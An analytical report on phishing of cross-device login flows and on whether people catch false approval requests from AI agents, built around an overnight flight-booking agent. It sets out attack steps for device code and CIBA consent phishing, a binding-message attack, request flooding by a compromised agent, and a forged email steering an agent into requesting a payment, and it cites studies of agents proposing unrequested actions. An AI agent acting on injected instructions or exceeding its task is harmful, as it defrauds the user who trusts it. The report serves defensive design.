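On 21 May the FBI published a warning, *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), about a second kit, first seen in April, that gives less technical criminals AI-written messages and a screen for tracking their targets. The warning includes no victim count. Cisco Talos has described an operator's control panel called ARToken, which shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. Green counted more than 25 kits using the technique by August, up from one or two at the start of the year.

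### What the figures count

| Source | Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntress | more than 340 | 19 February to 20 March 2026 | organisations with targeted accounts |
| Huntress | about 350 | two weeks to 23 March | compromises |
| Huntress | 113 | up to 23 March | further attempts that it blocked |
| Push Security | 37.5-fold rise | 2026, up to early April | phishing pages that it detected |
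| Huntress | 1,380% rise | January to April 2026, against July to December 2025 | attacks that it observed |
| Huntress | 533 | 13 to 30 April | events from one internet address |
| Huntress | 113 | 48 hours, 20 to 21 April | successful logins |
| Huntress | 26 | 3 to 27 July | critical incidents, affecting 23 accounts |

The 37.5-fold rise is in the number of phishing pages, not attacks. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, mentions a surge in attacks in its headline, but its text describes an increase in pages. Okta, a login company, likewise reported Push Security's earlier figure of a 15-fold rise in pages as a rise in attacks. One page can catch many people or nobody, so the number of victims may have grown much more slowly than the number of pages, or faster.

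The 1,380% rise reported in Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) is a rise in attacks, to almost 15 times as many. If Huntress compared plain totals, the monthly rate rose to about 22 times its earlier level, because the later period covers four months and the earlier one six. Huntress' later summary, *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, calls 344 organisations in a single wave "victims", a stronger word than the original report's "targeting".

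The last three rows come from Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026), which covers a second wave that used a different hosting company. Activity from that company had started to fall by July, and the EvilTokens wave had already tapered off. These declines could mean that fewer people were attacking, or that attackers had moved to other hosts.

Both companies sell protection against these attacks and count only what their own products and researchers detect. Their figures are good evidence that the technique went from rare to common within months. They don't show what share of people who receive a code enter it, so they aren't enough to estimate the risk to a single user. They also cover ordinary accounts, mostly at Microsoft, and not agents' requests for approval.

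### Blocking the flow

A company can block its staff's accounts from using device codes. Microsoft recommends this wherever possible and, according to Push Security, now advises it for any organisation that hasn't used the flow in the past 25 days. Administrators can first run the rule in a mode that only reports what it would block, then allow narrow exceptions. The FBI gives similar advice and adds that a company that can't restrict the flow completely should exempt its emergency accounts, so that a mistake doesn't lock everybody out.

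An office that never uses the device code flow to sign in printers or command-line tools can block it with almost no disruption. Blocking it can seriously disrupt a software company, and some services don't let administrators block it. With the flow blocked, a coding agent on a remote machine would need another way to sign in, such as a credential that the company issues to the agent itself. That takes more work to set up, but the user doesn't have to enter codes.

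Google limits the damage by preventing its device code flow from granting access to Gmail, Calendar or most of its other workplace services, so Push Security considers the flow a much less attractive target. Television apps don't need that access, but an agent that manages a calendar does, so it has to connect through an ordinary browser login.

Blocking device codes doesn't stop the related attacks on other OAuth flows that Volexity saw Russian groups turn to in March 2025. It does close one route for attackers, and most office workers rarely need device codes, so the block still seems worthwhile for them.

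### Known devices and networks

A company that needs the flow could allow it only for devices it manages or from its own network. The check has to apply to the device that will receive the tokens, because in a phishing attack the approving device is the victim's own laptop in their office. Denniss and colleagues point out that information about the approving device isn't always relevant to whether the receiving device is trustworthy.

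Taiwo and Dubree (2026), who investigate break-ins, report in *The New Hotness in Phishing* that device code phishing often gets past a company's access rules because the sign-in comes through a genuine Microsoft address.

A list of permitted networks is a much stronger defense than a check for suspicious ones. The EvilTokens attackers collected tokens from servers at Railway, a legitimate hosting company whose addresses Microsoft's risk scoring did not treat as suspicious. Storm-2372 used internet addresses in the same region as its targets, so a rule that flagged foreign logins could have missed its logins.

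Limiting the flow to known networks or managed devices can make legitimate sign-ins harder. A travelling employee might need to connect to the company network to sign a tool in. An agent in a rented data centre may change its address whenever it restarts, and allowing the whole data centre would also admit any attacker who rents a server there. A simple television may have no way to prove that it is a managed device.

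### Why short-lived codes stopped working

Denniss and colleagues recommended keeping codes valid long enough for a user to fetch a phone and log in, but short enough to limit phishing by email. Microsoft's codes last 15 minutes. This limit hindered the early campaigns because the attacker put the code in the message, and it expired unless the victim acted quickly.

The 2026 kits get around the code's short lifetime by requesting a code only when the victim opens the attacker's page, so a victim who opens the email two days late still gets a fresh code. In its report on these automated campaigns, Microsoft credits this change and the automation around it with a higher success rate. Denniss and colleagues had warned that a short lifetime wouldn't stop a phisher who supplied new codes in real time.

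Cutting the code's lifetime from 15 minutes to five would barely hinder an attacker whose victim is already at the page, but it would make sign-in harder for a legitimate user who has to find a phone and remember a password.

### Revoking the tokens

Huntress notes that tokens stolen through device code phishing still work after a password reset, and that the refresh token can be valid for up to 90 days. An administrator has to revoke the refresh token separately.

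Even then, Microsoft found that existing access tokens may keep working for up to an hour, and that attackers often use that time. It recommends temporarily disabling the account, which stops the intruder but also keeps the employee from working. Huntress suggests Continuous Access Evaluation, a Microsoft feature that lets a service act on a revocation before the token expires.

A fast response matters because attackers try to make their access permanent. In some of the 2026 cases, they registered their own device within ten minutes of the break-in. In others, they waited several hours and then created mailbox rules that hid or redirected messages. Whoever cleans up the account has to check for both unfamiliar devices and mailbox rules, because revoking tokens doesn't remove a mailbox rule.

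Revocation also affects legitimate agents. If an administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens at 02:00, the travel program loses its refresh token as well as the attacker. The program can keep working until its current access token expires, but then the user has to reconnect it, which can't happen at 03:00 while the user is asleep.

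## Can a backchannel request be abused in the same way?

Yes, an attacker who can send a CIBA request to someone's phone can try to persuade them to approve it. This attack is harder to start than device code phishing because the attacker needs a registered client and a way to identify the victim. But it takes less effort from the victim, who only has to open a notification and approve the request.

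*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026) examines both flows. The IETF published it in August as RFC 10027, its agreed advice on approvals that involve two devices. The RFC requires developers to assess the risks before they build such a flow, and advises them to avoid it if they can't reduce those risks enough. Kasselman also worked on the IETF draft that suggests CIBA for confirming an agent's actions.

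### How the attack works

Kasselman and colleagues call the attack cross-device consent phishing. With CIBA, it goes like this:

1. The attacker may first send the user a message that explains the coming request, for example as a security check.
2. The attacker starts a login or a purchase on their own device, in the user's name.
3. The client sends a CIBA request, and the authorization server notifies the user's phone.
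4. The user authenticates and approves.
5. The server issues the tokens, and the attacker's session gets the access.

The attack works because, as Tonge described, nothing authenticates the link between the device that starts the request and the phone, so the server can't tell whether the phone's owner is the person using the client. The only safeguard is the user's judgement, and Kasselman and colleagues consider users poorly equipped for this, since most have "expertise elsewhere".

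They therefore want the approval screen to explain who started the request, why, and what approving it will do. Refusing should be at least as easy as approving, and the screen should tell users to refuse any request that they neither started nor expected. This advice is sound for a shopper but harder to follow for someone with an agent. The user who wakes at 07:30 didn't start the Northwind request and could only have expected something like it. A person who regularly approves requests that software made overnight can no longer rely on surprise as a warning sign.

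### Requests that nobody asked for

An attacker who controls a registered client can send requests directly. An attacker who doesn't can look for an honest client that lets its visitors name any user. For example, if a shop's checkout page accepts a phone number and asks the bank of the number's owner for approval, anyone who knows the number can trigger a request.

In one of Kasselman and colleagues' examples, an attacker gets a list of a bank's customers and starts a transaction for each of them. Most customers ignore the notification, but a few approve it. If one person in 200 approved, 10,000 requests would produce 50 approvals without the attacker having to write any emails. Tonge and colleagues warned in their rules for banks that large numbers of unsolicited requests could cause distress as well as fraud.

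In another example, the attacker phones the customer, poses as the bank and asks them to review suspicious transactions. The attacker then triggers several transactions, and the customer correctly refuses each one, which makes the attacker's story more believable. When the attacker says that the money has to move to a new account, the customer approves the next request.

### A fraudulent request next to a genuine one

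Suppose an attacker manages to send a request in the user's name at 03:01, one minute after the travel program sends its own. The attacker's request is for another Northwind ticket at the same price, but with a stranger as the passenger. At 07:30 the user finds two notifications.

If both approval requests show only "Northwind Air, EUR 412.00", the user may think one is a repeat and approve both. A user who approves just one has an even chance of picking the wrong one. Binding messages don't help, because an absent user has no second screen to compare the message with.

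Tonge and colleagues suggest a scanned QR code or a short-lived identifier from the phone as alternatives, but both require the user to be at the device where the request starts. For the Northwind ticket, showing the passenger's name would help much more.

### Matching codes can mislead

Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, in *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, showed that a binding message can fail even when the user compares it carefully. Their attack is on FAPI-CIBA, the banks' version of the flow:

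1. The user enters a phone number on a device that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker enters the same number with an honest client.
3. The honest client creates a binding message, such as "NW-7K2P", and shows it to the attacker.
4. The attacker's device shows the same message to the user.
5. The honest client sends its request, and the user's phone displays "NW-7K2P".
6. The messages match, so the user approves.
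7. The honest client now treats the attacker as the user and opens the user's account to them.

The phone displays the honest client's name, but the attacker's device can impersonate that client. The attacker doesn't need the tokens, because the honest client uses them on the attacker's behalf.

In a variant, the attacker emails the user without waiting for them to start anything. The email includes the binding message and warns that the user's account will lose its connection to an app unless they confirm the connection. The user may have connected that app before, so the request looks plausible.

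Hosseyni and colleagues point out that it is difficult for the starting device to prove its identity to the user, which would be the obvious remedy, because the flow exists for devices with limited screens and keyboards. They reported the problem to the FAPI working group, which began to revise its text about the binding message.

### What the security proofs assume

The OpenID Foundation's *Formal Security Analysis of FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, DCR, DCM and FAPI-CIBA* (2023) announced that the same researchers had proved that the protocols meet their security goals, including that an attacker can't log in as somebody else. This is consistent with the attack above because the proof assumes that defences against the attack are in place and work. In the model, the user reliably learns which device they are dealing with, for example because their phone is close to only one device.

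That assumption doesn't fit the Northwind request, because the travel program runs in a data centre, where nobody is present to receive a binding message. The proof is still useful evidence about the rest of the protocol, such as whether tokens leak between honest parties, but it can't show that an absent user will recognise a false request.

Kasselman and colleagues summarise four other formal analyses, none of which covers CIBA itself:

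| What the researchers analysed | What they found |
|---|---|
| Self-Issued OpenID Provider v2, where users present their own credentials | a known replay attack works across devices; linking the devices beforehand prevents it |
| GNAP, a newer authorization protocol | the same attack works; a careful user can prevent it, at least in theory |
| Login approved through a push notification | attackers can deceive users into approving without breaking every factor |
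| Login approved by scanning a QR code | user education and extra checks can prevent attacks or make them less likely to succeed |

The push notification study is the most relevant because its messages follow the same pattern as CIBA's. The "careful user" in the GNAP result is part of a mathematical model, and real users may not be so careful, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

### What the server can no longer see

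When a user arrives through a browser redirect, the authorization server can collect signs of fraud from the browser, such as an unfamiliar IP address. With CIBA, the request comes from the client's server, so the authorization server doesn't get these signs from the browser. Tonge and colleagues warn that this could make a bank's fraud detection less effective.

The server can still examine the phone that answers the request, but in a phishing attack that phone is the user's own, so it will look normal.

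A bank can instead require clients to describe the device where a request started, but the travel program has no current device details to send at 03:00. An intruder who had taken over the program could also make up details that the bank would accept.

### Which defences still work when the user is asleep

| Defence | Main cost | Works at 03:00? | Stops a compromised client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User code | the user types it for every request | no | not if the client has kept the code |
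| Single-use identifier | the user fetches it on the phone and passes it on | only if issued the evening before | limits it to the identifiers it holds |
| Earlier ID token | the user has to connect the account in advance | yes | no |
| Proximity check | suitable hardware or a shared network | no | yes, but it blocks the genuine agent too |
| Location data | privacy, and errors with VPNs | hardly | no, if the client supplies the data |
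| Client vetting | time, money and fewer eligible developers | yes | no |

A user code stops strangers who know only a phone number from sending the user requests, but the travel program can't supply one at 03:00 because CIBA forbids clients to store it. The server can't check whether a client has obeyed this rule, so a dishonest client that receives the code once could keep using it until the user changes it.

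If the authorization server exempts the travel program from the code, the code gives no protection against requests from a compromised travel program.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a related check in which the server sends a one-time code to the phone and the user types it on the starting device. The user could do this at 07:30 but would have to open the laptop. An attacker already in contact with the victim could ask for the code.

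**Single-use identifiers.** If a client has to present a single-use identifier, such as the QR code Bragg suggested for shops, an attacker gains nothing from knowing the user's phone number. Tonge and colleagues highly recommend such identifiers but expect many banks to find them too inconvenient.

In principle, the user could give the travel program an identifier before going to bed, if the server let it stay valid all night. The agent could then make only one request. This would limit abuse very well, but the agent couldn't ask again if the fare changed at 04:00.

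An earlier ID token is the most practical way to identify an absent user. The server accepts the token only from the client that originally received it, so somebody who steals it also needs that client's credentials to use it.

A server that has replaced its signing keys may no longer be able to check the signatures on old tokens. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the server could skip the signature check and accept only tokens with a pairwise identifier, because it can still verify that the identifier belongs to this client.

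An ID token also prevents typing errors. Hosseyni and colleagues give the example of Alice entering "malice@as.com" instead of "alice@as.com". If Malice approves the request, Alice's device logs her in to Malice's account, where she might store private information.

The client must still check who is asking before it uses a stored token. Tonge and colleagues suggest that a QR code on a club card might be good enough at a till watched by a camera, but not in an online shop. Similarly, the travel program shouldn't send a request in a user's name just because someone typed that user's email address into a chat.

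Kasselman and colleagues recommend that developers include a proximity check if possible. A cable, NFC, Bluetooth or a shared network can show that the two devices are close together. An attacker in another country would then find it much harder to start a request that the victim's phone accepts. But the travel program's server is never near the user's phone, so the check would fail even if the user were awake.

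**Location data.** Comparing locations is easier to introduce but less reliable. A phone near a border may appear to be in the wrong country, and a VPN can make either device appear to be elsewhere. An attacker can also use a web page to get the victim's location from their browser, then fake the same location. An agent in a data centre has the same location for every request, genuine or fraudulent.

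If the provider vets each company before registering it as a client, an attacker has to create a convincing company or break into a real one. However, the checks cost money and could exclude small developers or people who run a personal agent at home.

Registration without such checks protects much less. The analysis by Hosseyni and colleagues includes dynamic client registration, a standard that lets clients register themselves and defines two optional ways to restrict who may register. If a server let anyone register a CIBA client, an attacker could choose a name such as "Travel Program" and send signed requests within minutes.

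A provider can also add limits that don't depend on the user. It can accept the travel program's requests only from known network addresses, so that someone who copies the program's key can't use it elsewhere. Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and tokens tied to the client's key reduce what an attacker gains from a false approval, though they don't prevent one.

### Is CIBA really harder to phish?

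Duende Software's *Best Current Practices for Cross-Device Flows* (2022) noted that CIBA and the device code flow have different security properties. The company's own login server supports both. Kasselman and colleagues go further and rate CIBA as less susceptible, though still vulnerable to an attacker who knows or can guess a user's identifier. The claim holds for some parts of the attack but not for others:

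| | Device code phishing | CIBA phishing |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs to start | often just the public identifier of a well-known application | control of a registered client, or an honest client that lets strangers name a user |
| How the attacker chooses a victim | anyone who enters the code | someone whose identifier the attacker knows |
| How the request reaches the victim | the attacker has to send a code | the real provider sends a notification |
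| What the victim has to do | open a page, enter a code and approve | open the notification and approve |
| What the attacker gets | the tokens | the tokens, or only a session with the honest client |

The first row shows CIBA's main advantage. If the provider vets its clients and those clients log users in before sending requests, a stranger can't easily start a request. A careless provider loses most of that advantage. Its users may even be easier to deceive than victims of device code phishing, because the notification comes from a service they trust and they have no code to enter.

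Kasselman and colleagues prefer a third option, FIDO cross-device authentication, in which a phone uses Bluetooth to prove it is near the other device. They recommend CIBA when this isn't available, and the device code flow only when neither is practical and nothing sensitive or valuable is involved. For the Northwind ticket, CIBA is the only one of the three that can reach the user, since Bluetooth needs two devices close together and a device code needs someone to enter it.

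### When the agent is the attacker's way in

In the CIBA attacks that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the attacker starts the request from a device that they control or imitate. When the user has an AI agent, the attacker may not need such a device. For example, the attacker could send the user a forged email saying that Northwind now requires a EUR 90 deposit, with the attacker's account as the payee. If the agent acts on the email, it will ask the user to approve the payment.

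The authorization server will detect nothing wrong, because the travel program is a registered client, its signature is valid, the ID token belongs to the right user, and the request comes from the usual data centre. The user has asked this agent to arrange a trip, so they expect a request from it. Client registration makes the false request more convincing here, because it arrives under a name the user trusts.

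Checking who sent the request can't prevent this fraud, because the legitimate client sent it. The user can detect the fraud only from the request's contents, such as an unfamiliar payee, so the defence depends on a trusted display showing those details and on the user reading them carefully.

### No documented attacks on CIBA

The sources used here document no case of criminals abusing a CIBA service. Kasselman and colleagues cite six publications on how to exploit the device code flow but none for CIBA, and their examples of CIBA attacks are hypothetical. Hosseyni and colleagues found their attack by analysing a formal model.

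This is weak evidence that CIBA is safe. Far fewer services offer it than offer device codes, and criminals have had little reason to build tools for it while device codes work so well against Microsoft accounts. A bank that suffered such an attack might also record it as payment fraud without publishing which protocol the attacker used.

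## Do people read the requests, and what happens when there are too many?

When a legitimate client sends a false request, only the user can catch it. Studies of bank customers, office workers and people who use AI agents suggest that users miss many false requests, and miss more when they expect a request or have already answered dozens.

### Bank customers and altered account numbers

Some banks confirm each transfer with a text message that contains a one-time code and the recipient's account number. A customer who compares that number with the intended one can notice if malware has changed it. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested how well this works by altering the account number during transfers at a simulated online bank. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*,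 the attack succeeded in 21% of cases when at least five digits were wrong, and in 61% when only one was.

A payee's name is easier to check than a long number, so users might do better with a screen that shows "Northwind Air". But a small change can matter just as much in a flight booking, where a ticket for 15 January differs from one for 14 January by one digit.

Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices using the confirmation method their own bank used. During the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false details on the web page that asked for the one-time password.

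Most of the customers didn't verify their transfers at all. Many others checked them against the details on the web page instead of the invoice. Those details were also false, so everything seemed to match. People with a technical background and people who had used several confirmation methods fell for the attack less often.

One remedy is to leave the details off the web page, so that anyone who wants to check has to go back to the invoice. Haupert and Gabert found that a German savings bank already did this for customers with a card reader, but showed full details to customers who got their codes by text message or app.

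The user who wakes at 07:30 has no invoice for the Northwind ticket. If they check the request against the chat, they may repeat the bank customers' mistake, because a compromised agent can describe the same false purchase there. It would be better to check it against their own calendar or the airline's website.

Both experiments were staged. People may check more carefully when their own savings are at stake. They may also check less carefully, because a real customer can go years without encountering a fraudulent transfer.

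### Sign-in prompts that nobody expected

Many companies protect staff accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which often asks employees to approve a prompt on their phone after they enter their password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger that prompt at will and wait for the employee to press "Approve".

*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports, based on Microsoft's studies, that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 real attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them, or about 750. One attack can include several requests, so the two figures don't conflict.

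Most of the people who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Attackers apparently sent each employee a few requests and then moved on to the next. Long bombardments seem to have been rare, so these figures don't show that they fail. In the United States, the requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people sign in for work and a prompt looks normal. An attacker who knew that somebody's agent worked overnight could send requests at breakfast time, when a prompt would also look normal.

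According to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024), Microsoft saw about 6,000 push notification attacks a day between June 2022 and July 2023. If 1% had worked, attackers would have got into about 60 accounts a day.

A single acceptance can also do a lot of damage. Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web and repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and gained greater permissions in tools such as Slack, according to SC Media's *Uber pins security breach on Lapsus ransomware group*. Uber blamed the hacking group Lapsus$, which it said typically used similar techniques and had also breached Microsoft, Cisco, Samsung, Nvidia and Okta that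 year. Repeated requests may not have caused all of those breaches.

### Number matching

Number matching requires the user to approve a login by typing the number shown on the login screen into the phone app, rather than just pressing a button.

Microsoft released number matching as a preview in November 2021. In October 2022, a month after the Uber breach, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended it in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* as an interim measure for organisations that couldn't yet adopt a phishing-resistant method. Microsoft switched it on for all Authenticator push notifications on 8 May 2023, according to SC Media's *Microsoft enables number matching for all Authenticator push notifications*. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to enforce number matching* explained that customers could not opt out.

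CISA gives two reasons why number matching works. An employee who isn't logging in can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by accident or just to stop the notifications. Each request also has its own number, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more.

Weinert reported that these attacks stopped in live customer environments once number matching was on and the prompt showed the application and the login's location. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, but it is plausible given how these measures work. An attacker can still contact the employee and pass on the number, for example while posing as technical support.

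Number matching works poorly with a background agent because an absent user has no login screen to copy a number from, just as they have no second screen for a binding message. If the user opened the laptop, the travel program could show a number in its chat window for the user to type into the phone. This would stop a stranger's request, because the stranger's number wouldn't appear in the user's chat. But it wouldn't stop a compromised agent, which could display the number for its own false request.

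CISA's advice on refusals is more useful for agents. It recommends that companies investigate denied sign-in requests, because an attacker who can trigger one may already have the password. A purchase the user refuses is worth investigating too, because the agent may have misread its task or acted on a forged email.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users usually expect an agent's requests, and they approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

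An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. A developer who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests has a 97% approval rate, whether those 30 were the only harmful requests or were all harmless and every harmful one was approved. The rate does limit how many harmful requests the developer can have refused, so if more than 30 were harmful, the developer must have approved some of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but believes such a high approval rate means many users approve by reflex. It also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So the same people do reject some requests, although rejecting a plan may only mean they wanted the work done differently.

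To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the request. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

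Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers all worked under the same artificial conditions. But the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

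Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| What they said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
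| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

People tend to overstate their own diligence, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than reported. The top rows are more encouraging for the Northwind ticket, because a purchase is consequential and the user might see only one such request a week.

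When requests come too often, some users turn them off. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't reveal what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they don't show how often skipping the prompts leads to harm.

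### Small extras that sound helpful

Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. The travel program's requests are more like those in a study of 113 US residents who didn't work in software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had each participant supervise an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

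One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had passed on to them, which included all seven extras. A third group set their own rules beforehand and saw only the requests that those rules left for them to decide. The table shows the share of people who approved each extra:

| Action that the user had not asked for | Decided on everything | Model checked first | Own rules first |
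|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
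| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People in the first group approved 94% of the necessary actions and two in five of the extra ones, so they did distinguish between the two kinds. They approved those extras even though the screen described each action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

This result is hard to explain by the number of requests. The first group answered 18 requests in an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. The second group answered ten in 120 seconds, or 12 seconds each, and approved slightly more of the extras. The difference in approvals may be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking less often made people stricter. Many of the extras sounded useful, such as cheap insurance, which a travel agent might reasonably suggest.

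An approval in this study isn't necessarily a mistake, because Yan counted an action as an extra if the task didn't require it, even if the participant was glad to have it. The participants also weren't spending their own money. The high figures in the last column need particular care, because people whose rules already blocked or allowed an action never saw the request.

These results suggest that the user in the Northwind purchase is more likely to miss an unnecessary add-on than an absurd price. If the agent added insurance that raised the total from EUR 412.00 to EUR 424.00, the user might well approve the purchase without ever having wanted the insurance.

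### Flooding the user with requests

A compromised agent can send the user many requests and wait for one to be approved by mistake. Kodathala and colleagues tested this attack on their gateway, Agent Step-Up, with up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. The approver was a program that read the main fields of each request and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% of the time for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.

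The attack succeeded in every trial without limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the 95% interval for the gateway's default limits is wide, from 39% to 78%.

These are the default limits:

- Each session can have one request waiting for an answer, and identical retries count as the same request.
- Each session can make at most six calls a minute.
- Each user can have at most three requests waiting across all sessions.
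- After three refusals, the gateway locks out whoever is sending the requests.

These limits reduce the attacker's number of chances without making the user any better at judging a request. If a user misses each false request with probability *p*, the chance of missing at least one of *n* requests is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With *p* at 20%, 30 requests succeed almost every time. If three refusals end the attack, the chance falls to 49%, which is close to what the gateway's tests found. The table applies the same formula to other miss rates:

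| Chance of missing one false request | 1 request | 3 requests | 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in Weinert's figure for a first sign-in prompt | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 86%, as for Anthropic's testers | 86% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

The limits help most when the user is already fairly careful. A user who approves 86% of dangerous requests will probably approve the first one, before any limit applies. The formula also assumes the user judges every request equally well. A real user might become suspicious after the second strange request, or get tired and approve the tenth.

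Developers can't assume that their agent software limits the number of waiting requests. Kodathala and colleagues measured flooding in seven cases and found no such limit in any of them. In five, a single step by the model created 20 requests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit opened 50 and left the installing company to add a limit.

The limits can also block an honest agent. If the gateway allows only one waiting request and the agent asks at 02:59 about a seat upgrade, it can't ask about the Northwind ticket at 03:00. A user who refuses three fares as too expensive would lock the agent out, so the provider needs to give the user an easy way to restore its access.

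For a sleeping user, a cap on waiting requests matters more than a limit per minute. Auth0's limit of five requests a minute for each user would let a compromised client send 1,350 between 03:00 and 07:30. If the requests were emailed and didn't expire overnight, all of them could be waiting when the user woke up, whereas a cap of three would leave at most three.

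## What happens when the answer comes late or never?

Between the request at 03:00 and an answer at 07:30, the fare can change, the travel program can restart, and the user can sleep through the notification. Suppose the night ends in one of these ways:

- **Unchanged fare.** The user approves at 07:30, and the ticket still costs EUR 412.00.
- **Higher fare.** Northwind withdraws its hold at 06:00 and raises the fare to EUR 455.00. The user approves at 07:30, with EUR 412.00 still on the phone.
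- **No answer.** The user hasn't responded by 09:00, and Northwind releases the fare.

### Three clocks

| | When it starts | When it ends | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | when the authorization server receives it | when `expires_in` runs out | the authorization server, after a proposal from the client |
| Access token | when the server issues it | when its own `expires_in` runs out | the authorization server |
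| The fare | when Northwind offers it | at 09:00, or earlier if Northwind changes it | Northwind |

CIBA has fields for how long the request and the token last but none for how long the fare is valid, so the client's developer has to coordinate the three lifetimes.

Even if the fare hasn't changed, the token can outlast it, because the token's lifetime starts when the client collects it, not when the user approves. If the travel program is down at 07:30 and collects a five-minute token at 08:58, the token is valid until 09:03, three minutes after the fare expires. A user who approves at 08:59 also leaves the program almost no time to buy. The client should therefore propose a request lifetime shorter than the full six hours, such as 21,300 seconds, which would close the request at 08:55 and leave five minutes for the purchase.

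Many providers allow far less time than that. The default in ZTrust's *CIBA Policy*, from another login provider, is 120 seconds, as at Ping Identity, though customers can change it. Every choice of lifetime has a drawback for the Northwind ticket:

| Choice | Documented example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 300 seconds at most for Auth0's phone notifications | the request expires at 03:05, while the user is asleep |
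| Long request | up to 72 hours for Auth0's emails | the user approves a fare that Northwind released two days ago |
| Short token | 120 seconds in CIBA's sample reply | a two-minute outage wastes the approval |
| Long token | 86,400 seconds in an Auth0 sample | the client can still place an order the next morning |

In *clients may want to influence lifetime of auth_req_id*, an entry in the CIBA issue tracker, Heenan proposed letting the client suggest how long a request stays valid. A payment in a shop might need only a few minutes, he argued, but a customer could reasonably have 24 hours or more to approve a scheduled transfer into savings. Another participant objected that long requests would burden the server. He also didn't want to encourage CIBA where the user had done nothing to start the request, because users might get used to approving unsolicited prompts. The same concern applies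 to an agent that asks for approval at 03:00. The participants settled on `requested_expiry`, which lets the client suggest a lifetime but which the server can ignore.

### Why silence has to mean no

If nobody has answered by 09:00, the agent must not buy the ticket. The user may be asleep, have a flat battery, or never have received the notification, so silence doesn't show that they agreed to spend EUR 412.00. Treating silence as approval would also let an attacker get a purchase approved by blocking the notification.

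Designs for controlling agents follow the same rule. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, distinguishes a forbidden call from one that is waiting for a requirement to be met, but blocks both. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that refuses an action if it can't reach a decision. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, the checkpoint never let an action through.

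The user may then lose a fare they wanted. A user who would rather have the agent buy than miss the deadline has to say so beforehand, since the agent can't infer that preference from an unanswered prompt.

### Refused, expired or never delivered

The agent should still record why it has no approval, because the next step depends on the reason:

| What the client receives | What probably happened | What the agent should do |
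|---|---|---|
| `access_denied` | the user refused | stop, and ask why in the chat |
| `expired_token` | the user didn't answer, or never got the notification | report that there was no answer |
| no reply to a polling call | a network or server fault | poll again for the same request |
| no reply to the order | the purchase may or may not have gone through | ask Northwind before ordering again |

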